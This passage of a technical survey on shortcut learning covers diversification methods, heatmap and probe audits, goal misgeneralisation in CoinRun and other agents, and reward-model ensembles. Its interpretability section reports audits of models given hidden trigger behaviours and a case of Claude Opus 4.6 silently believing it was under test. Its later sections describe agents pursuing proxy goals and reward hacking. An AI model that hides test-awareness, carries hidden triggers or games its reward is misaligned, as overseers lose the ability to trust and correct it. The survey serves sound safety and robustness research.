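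where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the probability that the models would disagree if each picked its answer at random using its own probabilities. Suppose the first model gives a cow on sand a 90% chance of being a camel. If the second model does the same, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives "camel" only 10%, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20.

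This loss is based on a worst-case argument. The right answers on the unlabelled photographs are unknown, but the right model is assumed to be among those that fit the labelled photographs nearly as well as possible. The first model's error rate on the unlabelled photographs is then at most its rate of disagreement with the model in that set that differs from it most.

D-BAT also did well when the shortcut and the label were completely correlated. On digits whose colour always matched the label in training, the better of two models reached 90.2% accuracy when colour became random, compared with 12.3% for standard training. On digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks, accuracy on the photographs rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled set showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Unlabelled data that differ from the eventual task can help, but may help much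 less.

Badly chosen unlabelled data can add a new shortcut. If a different camera took the unlabelled photographs, the second model could learn to recognise that camera and reverse the background model's answers only on its pictures. It would then fit the labels and disagree on the unlabelled photographs without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues think larger networks do this more easily, which may be one reason the best weight for the penalty ranged from 1 to one millionth across their experiments.

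### Which unlabelled data each loss needs

Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information, which Lee and colleagues use, the wrong measure because it treats two models that give opposite answers on every unlabelled case as having no diversity. Lee and colleagues in turn object to direct disagreement because the opposite answers may come from the same feature. Each criticism is right for some unlabelled data. The table assumes that half the animals are cows and shows what happens when one head recognises the animal and the other the background, which is the result both methods want.

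| Unlabelled photographs with the usual background | How often the heads agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 25% | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

D-BAT's loss is lowest when the heads never agree, so it favours this pair if every cow is on sand and every camel on grass. DivDis's loss is lowest when the heads are independent, so it favours this pair if half the photographs have the usual background.

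Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove a version of this for points in a square. The true label depends on whether a point is left or right of the centre, and the shortcut on whether it is above or below. Labelled points come only from the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree. The first model follows the shortcut, and the second can have any straight line through the centre as its boundary. For the comparison, they train DivDis's models one at a time, as D-BAT does.

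| Unlabelled points | Second model with D-BAT | Second model with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut always wrong | The true rule | A diagonal line halfway between the shortcut and the true rule |
| Shortcut right half the time | The reverse of the shortcut | The true rule |

The diagonal line disagrees with the shortcut on exactly half of the unlabelled points, as independence requires. The reversed shortcut misclassifies every labelled point, so in that case the reward for disagreement has outweighed the labels.

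Networks trained on images that pair a digit with a car or truck followed the same pattern. D-BAT did best when the digit indicated the wrong class in every unlabelled image, and DivDis did best when it indicated the right class in half of them. Moving away from the best proportion lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and neither changing the penalty weight nor adding more models made up for the drop.

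A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't count the unlabelled cases that break it. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks the developer to specify only their minimum share. If that is 10% of 1,000 unlabelled photographs, ACE finds the 50 most likely to get "cow" from the first head and "camel" from the second, and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same for the 50 most likely to get the opposite answers, and leaves the other photographs alone. The heads can then agree on ordinary cases, which D-BAT's loss discourages.

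In theory, the right pair of heads has the lowest possible loss whenever the true share of counterexamples is at least the chosen minimum, but the choice of minimum still affected performance in experiments. Across six datasets with complete correlation, ACE with a minimum of 10% beat the other methods when 10% of the unlabelled cases were counterexamples, but its performance fell as counterexamples became more common. With a minimum of 50%, it did best when at least half of the cases were counterexamples and poorly when fewer were.

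### Architecture and the number of models

Benoit and colleagues also show that disagreement alone can't identify the right rule, because a flexible network can fit the labelled data while giving any combination of answers on the unlabelled cases. They prove that for n unlabelled cases, there can be 2n − 1 models that all do no better than chance, even though any two of them agree on at most half the cases. For a thousand photographs, that is 1,999 models. The methods work only if the right rule is easy for the network to learn once the penalty discourages the shortcut.

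The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. In tests on the modified Waterbirds data and on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. No combination was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would work.

Training more models made little difference. With the second-best network on Waterbirds, D-BAT's best model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether there were two, three, four or five models. For DivDis, the figure stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, far below the 82.4% Lee and colleagues had reported. These figures already assume that somebody always picks the best model, so labelling more cases wouldn't have raised them.

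Which network works best can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two shortcuts, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that the image network ResNet-18 tends to learn. They then changed only the unlabelled images. When the first shortcut was always wrong in those images and the second was right half the time, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. When they swapped the two proportions, it reached 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with ResNet-18.

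### When the unlabelled data share the shortcut

If every unlabelled cow also stands on grass and every camel on sand, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background agree on every photograph. The disagreement losses then penalise this pair exactly as much as a pair of background heads, so training does not favour separating the two features. In experiments by Benoit and colleagues, both methods fell to chance as the correlation between the shortcut and the intended feature became nearly complete in the unlabelled data.

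Agreement is therefore reassuring only if there is reason to think the unlabelled data include cases where the shortcut fails. If every collapsed lung in a hospital's archive appears with a drain, a few hundred unlabelled scans from the emergency department, where patients may not have a drain yet, would be more useful than 100,000 from wards that drain every collapsed lung. The hospital can know this from how it collected the scans, without reading any of them.

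Disagreement alone does not show that the unlabelled data contains counterexamples, because these methods train the heads to disagree. With a minimum of 10%, ACE would push its heads to disagree on 100 of 1,000 photographs even if none of them was a counterexample. A developer therefore has to look at the disputed cases. If most are cows on sand, the heads have probably separated the animal from the background, and a few labels will show which head is right. If the cases have nothing in common, the heads may differ in some arbitrary way. To find out whether a model already in use relies on the shortcut, the developer also has to run that model on the newly labelled cases, because disagreement between two specially trained heads is not direct evidence about another model.

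Models can also disagree because they rely on different features. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) trained one model on the outlines in each image and another that was limited to small patches, so it relied mostly on colour and texture. They then used co-training, in which both models label the unlabelled images and their most confident labels go into a shared training set. The task was to recognise gender in photographs, and in the labelled set all of the women and none of the men were blond. Standard training on the labelled photographs reached 67.1% accuracy. When hair colour and gender were unrelated in the unlabelled photographs, a final model trained on the shared set reached 92.0%.

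Jain and colleagues then repeated the experiment with unlabelled photographs that had the same complete correlation. The final model reached only 78.5%, below the 80.9% that the outline model had reached without any unlabelled data. Co-training still improved the patch model from 69.4% to 76.5%. The outline model can't detect hair colour, so it made mistakes that contradicted the hair-colour rule, and the patch model learned from them. This partial success depended on choosing a model that couldn't detect the shortcut, which a developer can do only after suspecting that the shortcut involves colour.

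### Generating the cases to disagree on

When no real images break the correlation, a developer can try to generate images that do. Pagliardini and colleagues tried altering each input slightly until two models disagreed about it. This worked for two-dimensional points but not for images, because a change too small to see can usually make two networks disagree, and the resulting image wouldn't help a person tell which features the networks use.

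In *Mitigating Biases with Diverse Ensembles and Diffusion Models*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained one on 34,998 pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation always indicated the same label, and another on 1,634 faces in which age, gender and ethnicity always did. Both models generated combinations absent from their training data, such as a shape in a colour it never had in training.

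The diffusion model's training time mattered. Early in training, it generated many new combinations, but the images were poor. Later, the images were recognisable and some still showed new combinations. After still more training, the images were nearly perfect but seldom showed anything new. The researchers generated about 100,000 images at each of many stages and trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on them, using five different losses. They report that using the best generated images produced about as much diversity as methods that use additional real data. A later version of the work appeared at a 2025 workshop as *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*.

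The researchers used a classifier trained on the full dataset, where every combination occurs, to count the new combinations among the shapes. A developer whose data contain no counterexamples can't train such a classifier, and would have to judge by eye when to stop. The approach also might not work for chest drains, because a generator whose training images show drains only alongside collapsed lungs may not learn to draw one without the other.

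*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) searches for a single case, rather than a large set, to distinguish two causal models that fit the observations equally well. Among the interventions on which the models' predictions differ, it looks for the one that requires the fewest resources. For the cow and camel classifiers, that might mean replacing the grass under one cow with sand. The person making the edit already knows the correct label because the photograph still shows a cow.

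## Inspecting explanations and internal representations

A model that detects chest drains and a model that detects air around the lung give the same answers on the hospital archive, but they compute those answers differently. A radiologist who can see what each model responds to may therefore be able to reject the drain detector after looking at a few ordinary X-rays, without needing one on which the two models disagree.

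### Heatmaps, concepts and influential examples

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its effect on the model's output, and developers usually display the scores as a heatmap. The simplest score is the input gradient, the sensitivity of the output F to each pixel. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a blank image x̄ to the actual image x, so the score for pixel i is

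(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

We can apply both to the four rules that fit the archive perfectly. Let a be 1 if the scan shows air around the lung and d be 1 if it shows a drain. The table gives each rule's scores for air and drain on a scan that shows both, using a scan with neither as the blank image.

| Rule | F | Gradient (air, drain) | Integrated gradients (air, drain) |
|---|---|---|---|
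| Follow the air | a | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Follow the drain | d | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Positive if either is present | a + d − ad | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Positive only if both are present | ad | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both methods separate the first two rules. The gradient is zero for the third rule because either feature alone is enough, so a small change in one has no effect. Integrated gradients avoids that problem but gives the last two rules the same scores, even though one would detect an untreated collapsed lung and the other would miss it. A heatmap can show which parts of an image matter without showing how the model combines them.

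A second type of explanation measures a model's response to a concept the developer chooses. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the developer collects images that show the concept, such as scans with a drain, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on them from those on other images. The classifier's weights give a direction v. If h is the list of activations for a scan, ∇F(h) · v measures how the diagnosis would respond to a small step from h along v. In the archive, however, every scan with a drain also shows a collapsed lung, so v could represent either. The developer would need scans from elsewhere to tell the two apart.

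The third type ranks training examples by their influence on one prediction. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how the loss on a test case would change if a training example had slightly more weight. If the most influential examples for a scan with a drain all have drains too, the developer has reason to investigate.

### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, and it is easy to miss a strategy that a model uses on only some images. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the heatmaps for a class and groups similar ones into clusters for a person to inspect. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

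The best-known shortcut found with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, was in a classifier for pictures of horses. Some of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in the corner, and one cluster of heatmaps highlighted the tag instead of the animal. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made the classifier call it a horse. Ordinary test scores didn't reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags. SpRAy also exposed a model that used the padding around images.

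The tag suited clustering because it appeared in only some horse pictures, and always in about the same place. If every horse picture had the tag, the heatmaps might form a single cluster, though a person could still notice the tag in it. Drains are harder because their position varies, and in Delzer and Bender's comparison SpRAy often failed to produce usable clusters.

### A test with planted shortcuts

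The researchers in such success stories often had some idea of what they were looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

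The test for reliance on the artefact was to add it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% moved to the artefact's class, the network counted as a shortcut model. A network counted as sound only if fewer than 10% moved, for every class and all three artefacts.

They then compared heatmaps using a visual similarity measure that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag in the bone-age task. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it traces the output back to the pixels.

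| Heatmaps compared | A high value means | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | The method reveals a known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Shortcut and sound models on an untagged image | No warning without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut and sound models on a tagged image | Risk of a false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
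| Sound model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | Risk of a false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when a model used it and, somewhat less, when a model ignored it. In the dog task, however, the gradient maps of the model that ignored the tag resembled the map of the tag more closely than those of the shortcut model did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to remove the tag and see whether the model's answer changes, but it isn't proof of a shortcut.

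The second row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of untagged images don't reveal the shortcut, but three of the four values indicate only weak similarity on their own scale, so the two models' maps did differ. Two sound models with different random seeds might differ just as much, and the measure doesn't include that comparison as a baseline. A developer with one model also has no second map to compare.

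All the heatmap methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. One likely reason is that a heatmap can highlight the background but can't show that the model relies on its sharpness. When the researchers tested for each shortcut directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between shortcut and sound models. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

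Ranking training examples worked for all three artefacts, including the blur, in that more of the top examples contained the artefact when the model relied on it. But somebody had to choose a test image with the artefact and then notice what the top examples had in common.

Finally, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table gives median ratings.

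| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a neutral rating that wouldn't stop a hospital from using a defective model.

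### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) soon replied, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, that explanations contain more evidence than people can use. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 sound ones on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from single explanations which of the remaining 60 models used the shortcut. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, which makes different types of explanation easy to compare.

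The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for each, in that order.

| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (shapes in a room) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80%, 83%, 72% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Influential training examples | 89%, 88%, 80% | 68%, 87%, 70% |
| Extracted concepts | 72%, 71%, 74% | 60%, 72%, 57% |

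On 3dshapes, the shortcut models could be identified from heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the images had no artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have let a person identify the models.

The earlier similarity scores are also hard to interpret, because pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, close to the 1.000 scored by an ideal artificial heatmap. The new classifier got 82% right with the ideal heatmaps and 51% with noise.

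The two papers are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues show that people usually fail to find an unfamiliar shortcut with these tools, and Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations still contain information about it. But a developer can't easily use that information. The classifier was trained on 140 models, half of them with the artefact it was meant to detect, and nobody can build that training set for an unknown shortcut. It may also have learned to detect some other effect of training on altered images, which would help explain its success on unrelated classes.

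### How early a network settles on an answer

Early layers of a network tend to detect simple features and later layers more complex ones. If a network reaches a difficult diagnosis in its first few layers, it may be using something much simpler than the disease. *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics* (Murali, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measures how early a network reaches its prediction using prediction depth. At each layer, the method finds the training images with the most similar activations and takes their most common label. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which that label no longer changes.

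The first test of prediction depth used handwritten Japanese characters, with an added white patch whose position indicated the character in every training image. The average prediction depth fell from about 5 to 1.1, lower than the 2.2 for ordinary handwritten digits. Accuracy on characters without the patch was about 8%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The experiment shows that low prediction depth can be a warning sign even when the shortcut is completely correlated with the label.

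The same was true of a COVID-19 dataset with positive and negative X-rays from different sources. In a network with 121 layers, many images had a prediction depth between 1 and 4, and heatmaps for the fourth layer highlighted areas outside the lungs. For collapsed lungs in the NIH data, the distribution of prediction depths had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two peaks were visible after one pass through the training data. The average depth was 53 when every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75 when none did.

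To interpret such numbers, a developer needs an idea of how hard the task should be, because a very large pneumothorax, for example, might be easy to recognise without a shortcut. A shortcut as complex as the disease also would not produce an early peak. Murali and colleagues argue that networks ignore such features. In one experiment, each image had two halves that both predicted the label perfectly, and the intended half showed a piece of clothing. When the other half was a simple digit, the network's score fell to 51% with that half blanked out. When it was a photograph of a plane or car, which is harder to classify than clothing, the network still scored 99%. But the complex shortcut could not improve accuracy here, because the clothing already predicted the label perfectly. If the intended feature is noisy, a complex shortcut could improve accuracy, so a network would be more likely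 to learn it.

### Present in the network or used for the answer

Researchers often look for a feature inside a network by training a probe (a simple classifier) on its activations. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) notes that probes can often recover attributes such as sex or race from the representations of medical images. This shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the last layer has one activation for air and one for a drain, and the network's output is 1 × air + 0 × drain. A probe can detect the drain perfectly, even though the drain activation has no effect on the diagnosis.

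Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, found this difference in real networks. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs using data in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 99.5% of cases. A probe recovered sex from this network with an AUC of 0.924. The AUC was almost the same (0.909) for a network trained on balanced data, although that network's worst-group accuracy was much higher.

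When two features always occur together, a probe can't establish that a network represents a particular one of them. If drains and air always appear together in a set of chest X-rays, a probe trained to find drains will succeed on a network that represents only air.

Varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute gives better evidence that the network uses it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called ShorT. The method adds a second output that predicts a demographic attribute, such as age, and varies how that output's training signal affects the shared layers, so that some versions of the model encode the attribute more strongly than others. The model's fairness shouldn't change systematically with the strength of the encoding if the encoding is incidental, so a systematic change means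 the training setup produces a shortcut.

ShorT can detect a shortcut but can't measure its size. It also needs a wide range of encoding strengths. In simulations, the random seed alone sometimes changed the encoding a lot, so developers have to check that their intervention controls it. Measuring fairness also requires labelled patients from the relevant groups, and some of those groups are empty in a completely correlated dataset.

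### Comparing heatmaps with a reference model

The method of Achara and colleagues, OSCAR, looks for use of a known attribute by comparing the heatmaps of three models. One is the model under audit, T. The second, R, learns the same task from data balanced by the attribute, and the third, S, learns to predict the attribute itself. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each heatmap and takes each region's median rank over the test images. It then calculates the correlation between the rankings of T and S that R doesn't explain:

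ρ(T, S given R) = (ρ_TS − ρ_TR · ρ_SR) / √((1 − ρ_TR²)(1 − ρ_SR²)).

If T and S have a correlation of 0.6 and each has a correlation of 0.5 with R, the partial correlation between T and S controlling for R is 0.47. If each has a correlation of 0.75 with R, it is only 0.09, because most of the similarity between T and S comes from regions that also matter to a model with less reason to use the shortcut.

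When counterexamples made up 0.5% of the training images, this partial correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50 that recognised blond hair, with gender as the attribute, and 0.91 for one that detected fluid around the lungs, with sex as the attribute. As the share of counterexamples rose to 40%, the first correlation became negative and the second fell towards zero.

The maps also helped correct the hair model. Reducing the influence of shortcut regions and increasing the influence of task regions raised its worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while randomly shifted maps left it at about 21%. For the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, perhaps because signs of a patient's sex are spread over much of the image.

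A single map for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) therefore keeps a separate map for each image and sorts the maps into recurring patterns, usually eight. Of the ten most typical images in one pattern for the hair model, nine showed men, eight showed blond hair, and the model got nine wrong. Patterns learned from half of the test images also helped find errors in the other half.

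They tested the maps by intervening on the models. On Waterbirds, covering the regions that mattered for the task lowered one network's accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, while covering random regions lowered it by 2.6 points. Covering the shortcut regions did not reduce the 41.6-point gap between the best and worst groups. Weakening those regions inside the network and strengthening the task regions reduced the gap by 9.7 points. Location was less informative when the shortcut was a hospital's tissue stain or an image's source, which can affect every part of a picture.

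Both methods need labels for the suspected attribute and enough counterexamples to train the reference model. A developer who has those can also measure worst-group accuracy directly, so the main benefit of either method is learning where the shortcut appears. The 2026 method finds several patterns for a single known attribute, and its paper suggests using other methods to find candidate attributes first.

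*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), by contrast, needs no attribute labels. It takes held-out images that a model correctly assigns to a class and images that the model wrongly assigns to the same class, then searches the activations for a small set of directions that produces that answer for both. If a model labels both a waterbird on water and a landbird on water as "waterbird", the shared direction may represent water. The search depends on such errors, so it needs counterexamples to the shortcut.

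### Reading the activations of language models

For language models, researchers would like a readable list of what a model represents, so that nobody has to guess the shortcut first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the activations h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, with nearly all of the weights a equal to zero.

People or other models then label each direction by looking at the texts that give it a high weight. The usual reason for this extra step is that single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues instead that most neurons in current models are understandable without a dictionary.

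Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned language model with the same neuron in the original, using models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as a response to a secret trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviours. Using neurons to detect harmful text generally worked better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output direction to the activations changed the model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods did. This kind of intervention can show that a feature drives the output.

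Another approach translates activations directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions can include things that the text never states, such as a user's likely gender or occupation. A developer could then test whether such a cue changes the model's answers when it shouldn't.

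Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods. In blind audits of a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it.

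Interpretability teams have become less ambitious about fully explaining how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from reverse-engineering models to more immediate safety problems, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A developer who finds no suspicious cue with them therefore still has to change the inputs and see how the model responds.

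## Agents and reward models that learn a proxy for the goal

Changing the inputs can also reveal which goal a trained agent has learned. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to favour those that lead to more reward. A proxy is a goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in the cases at hand, so it is equivalent to a shortcut. If both goals earn full reward in every training and test environment, you can't tell from the score which one the agent pursues.

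### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

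The agent still collects many coins by accident, because they lie in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline meant to measure how often an agent gets the coin by accident reached 55.50%. The trained agent kept moving to the right after missing a coin, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

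The proxies "move right" and "go to the wall" both fit this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The critic, a second network used in training to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, so a developer who inspected only the critic would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the policy.

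In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape was supposed to matter.

### Loss of skill, wrong goals and wrong rewards

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a loss of skill, using an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. During training, a partner always visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. When they gave it a partner that used a wrong order, it moved past obstacles as well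 as before but followed the partner and collected one penalty after another. It did this even though the penalties were visible to it and it would have scored better by doing nothing.

The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the model in the dialogue asked for their values before answering. When a user then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" The examples fit both the rule "ask for the unknown values" and the rule "ask something before you answer".

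Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill. For a sequence of states and actions τ, they calculate

p_agent(τ) = Σ over goals R of p(τ | R) · η(R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of each goal and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave this way. They compare the result with the same sum over policies that don't aim at anything. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 99.99% that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 7% for a policy that got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

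Rewarding the wrong thing is a separate mistake from learning the wrong goal. If CoinRun had rewarded agents for reaching the end of the level, an agent that ran past the coin would have scored well wherever the coin was. The actual reward was correct, so the score dropped once the coin moved. When a test level separates the goal from the proxy, the score therefore reveals that the agent learned the proxy only if the reward is correct.

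### How many training levels have to separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that such a small share isn't always enough. A policy that pursues the proxy can be near-optimal. If the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of the levels separate the proxy from the goal, the policy's average reward is at most α below the best possible. Training that can stop anywhere within ε of the best may therefore return this policy whenever α ≤ ε.

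In the main experiment, a mouse searched a maze for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese unless about 10% of training levels put the cheese elsewhere. A task with keys and chests also needed about 10% of levels to break the usual pattern, while a task in which the cheese usually lay on a dish needed only 1%. The original finding about goals still holds, but the 2% figure is specific to CoinRun.

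Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on the levels where the agent has the most regret:

regret = best possible reward in the level − the agent's reward.

For a mouse that always heads for the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when it isn't, so the method finds the rare levels where the cheese is elsewhere and repeats them. In the corner maze, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were like this. If no such levels exist, repeating levels can't help, but a version that also edited levels succeeded when its edits could create them.

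The method depends on a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the task with keys and chests, a version that used the agent's own best past result as this estimate did worse than standard training. The method also requires the reward to be correct in the unusual levels.

### Reward models and the answers they were never tested on

Designers can write a program that checks whether a character has reached a coin, but not one that checks whether an answer is helpful. Instead, they often ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict the choices. The model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to

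P(people prefer answer B to answer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer can then generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use the scores as the reward for training a language model. The second approach usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

maximise (average score) − λ · (distance from the original model).

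In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether accuracy on held-out comparisons shows that a reward model is safe to use in this way. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. At the largest size, the models' accuracy on comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

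The reward models disagreed more as the researchers trained a language model against one of them. This is underspecification again, but training adds a difficulty because it favours answers that the reward model overrates. It therefore moves the language model away from the kind of answers on which anyone had checked the reward model. In the earlier experiments with retrained networks, the new test data didn't depend on any network's mistakes.

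Averaging several reward models helps if their mistakes differ. The table shows how often the summary chosen from a set of candidates beat a summary from the original language model.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the mistakes. A language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single models. In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, the language model detected more cases than the judge did where further training made the answers worse.

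### Mistakes that every reward model makes

Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the models share. If r* is the true quality of an answer, b the shared error and eᵢ the error peculiar to model i, then the average of k scores is

r* + b + (1/k) · Σ eᵢ.

Averaging five reward models with independent errors of equal size cuts the typical size of the independent error by more than half, but the shared bias b stays the same. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for the language model itself, which converges on the behaviour favoured by the biased average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between the reward models does not reveal the shared bias either.

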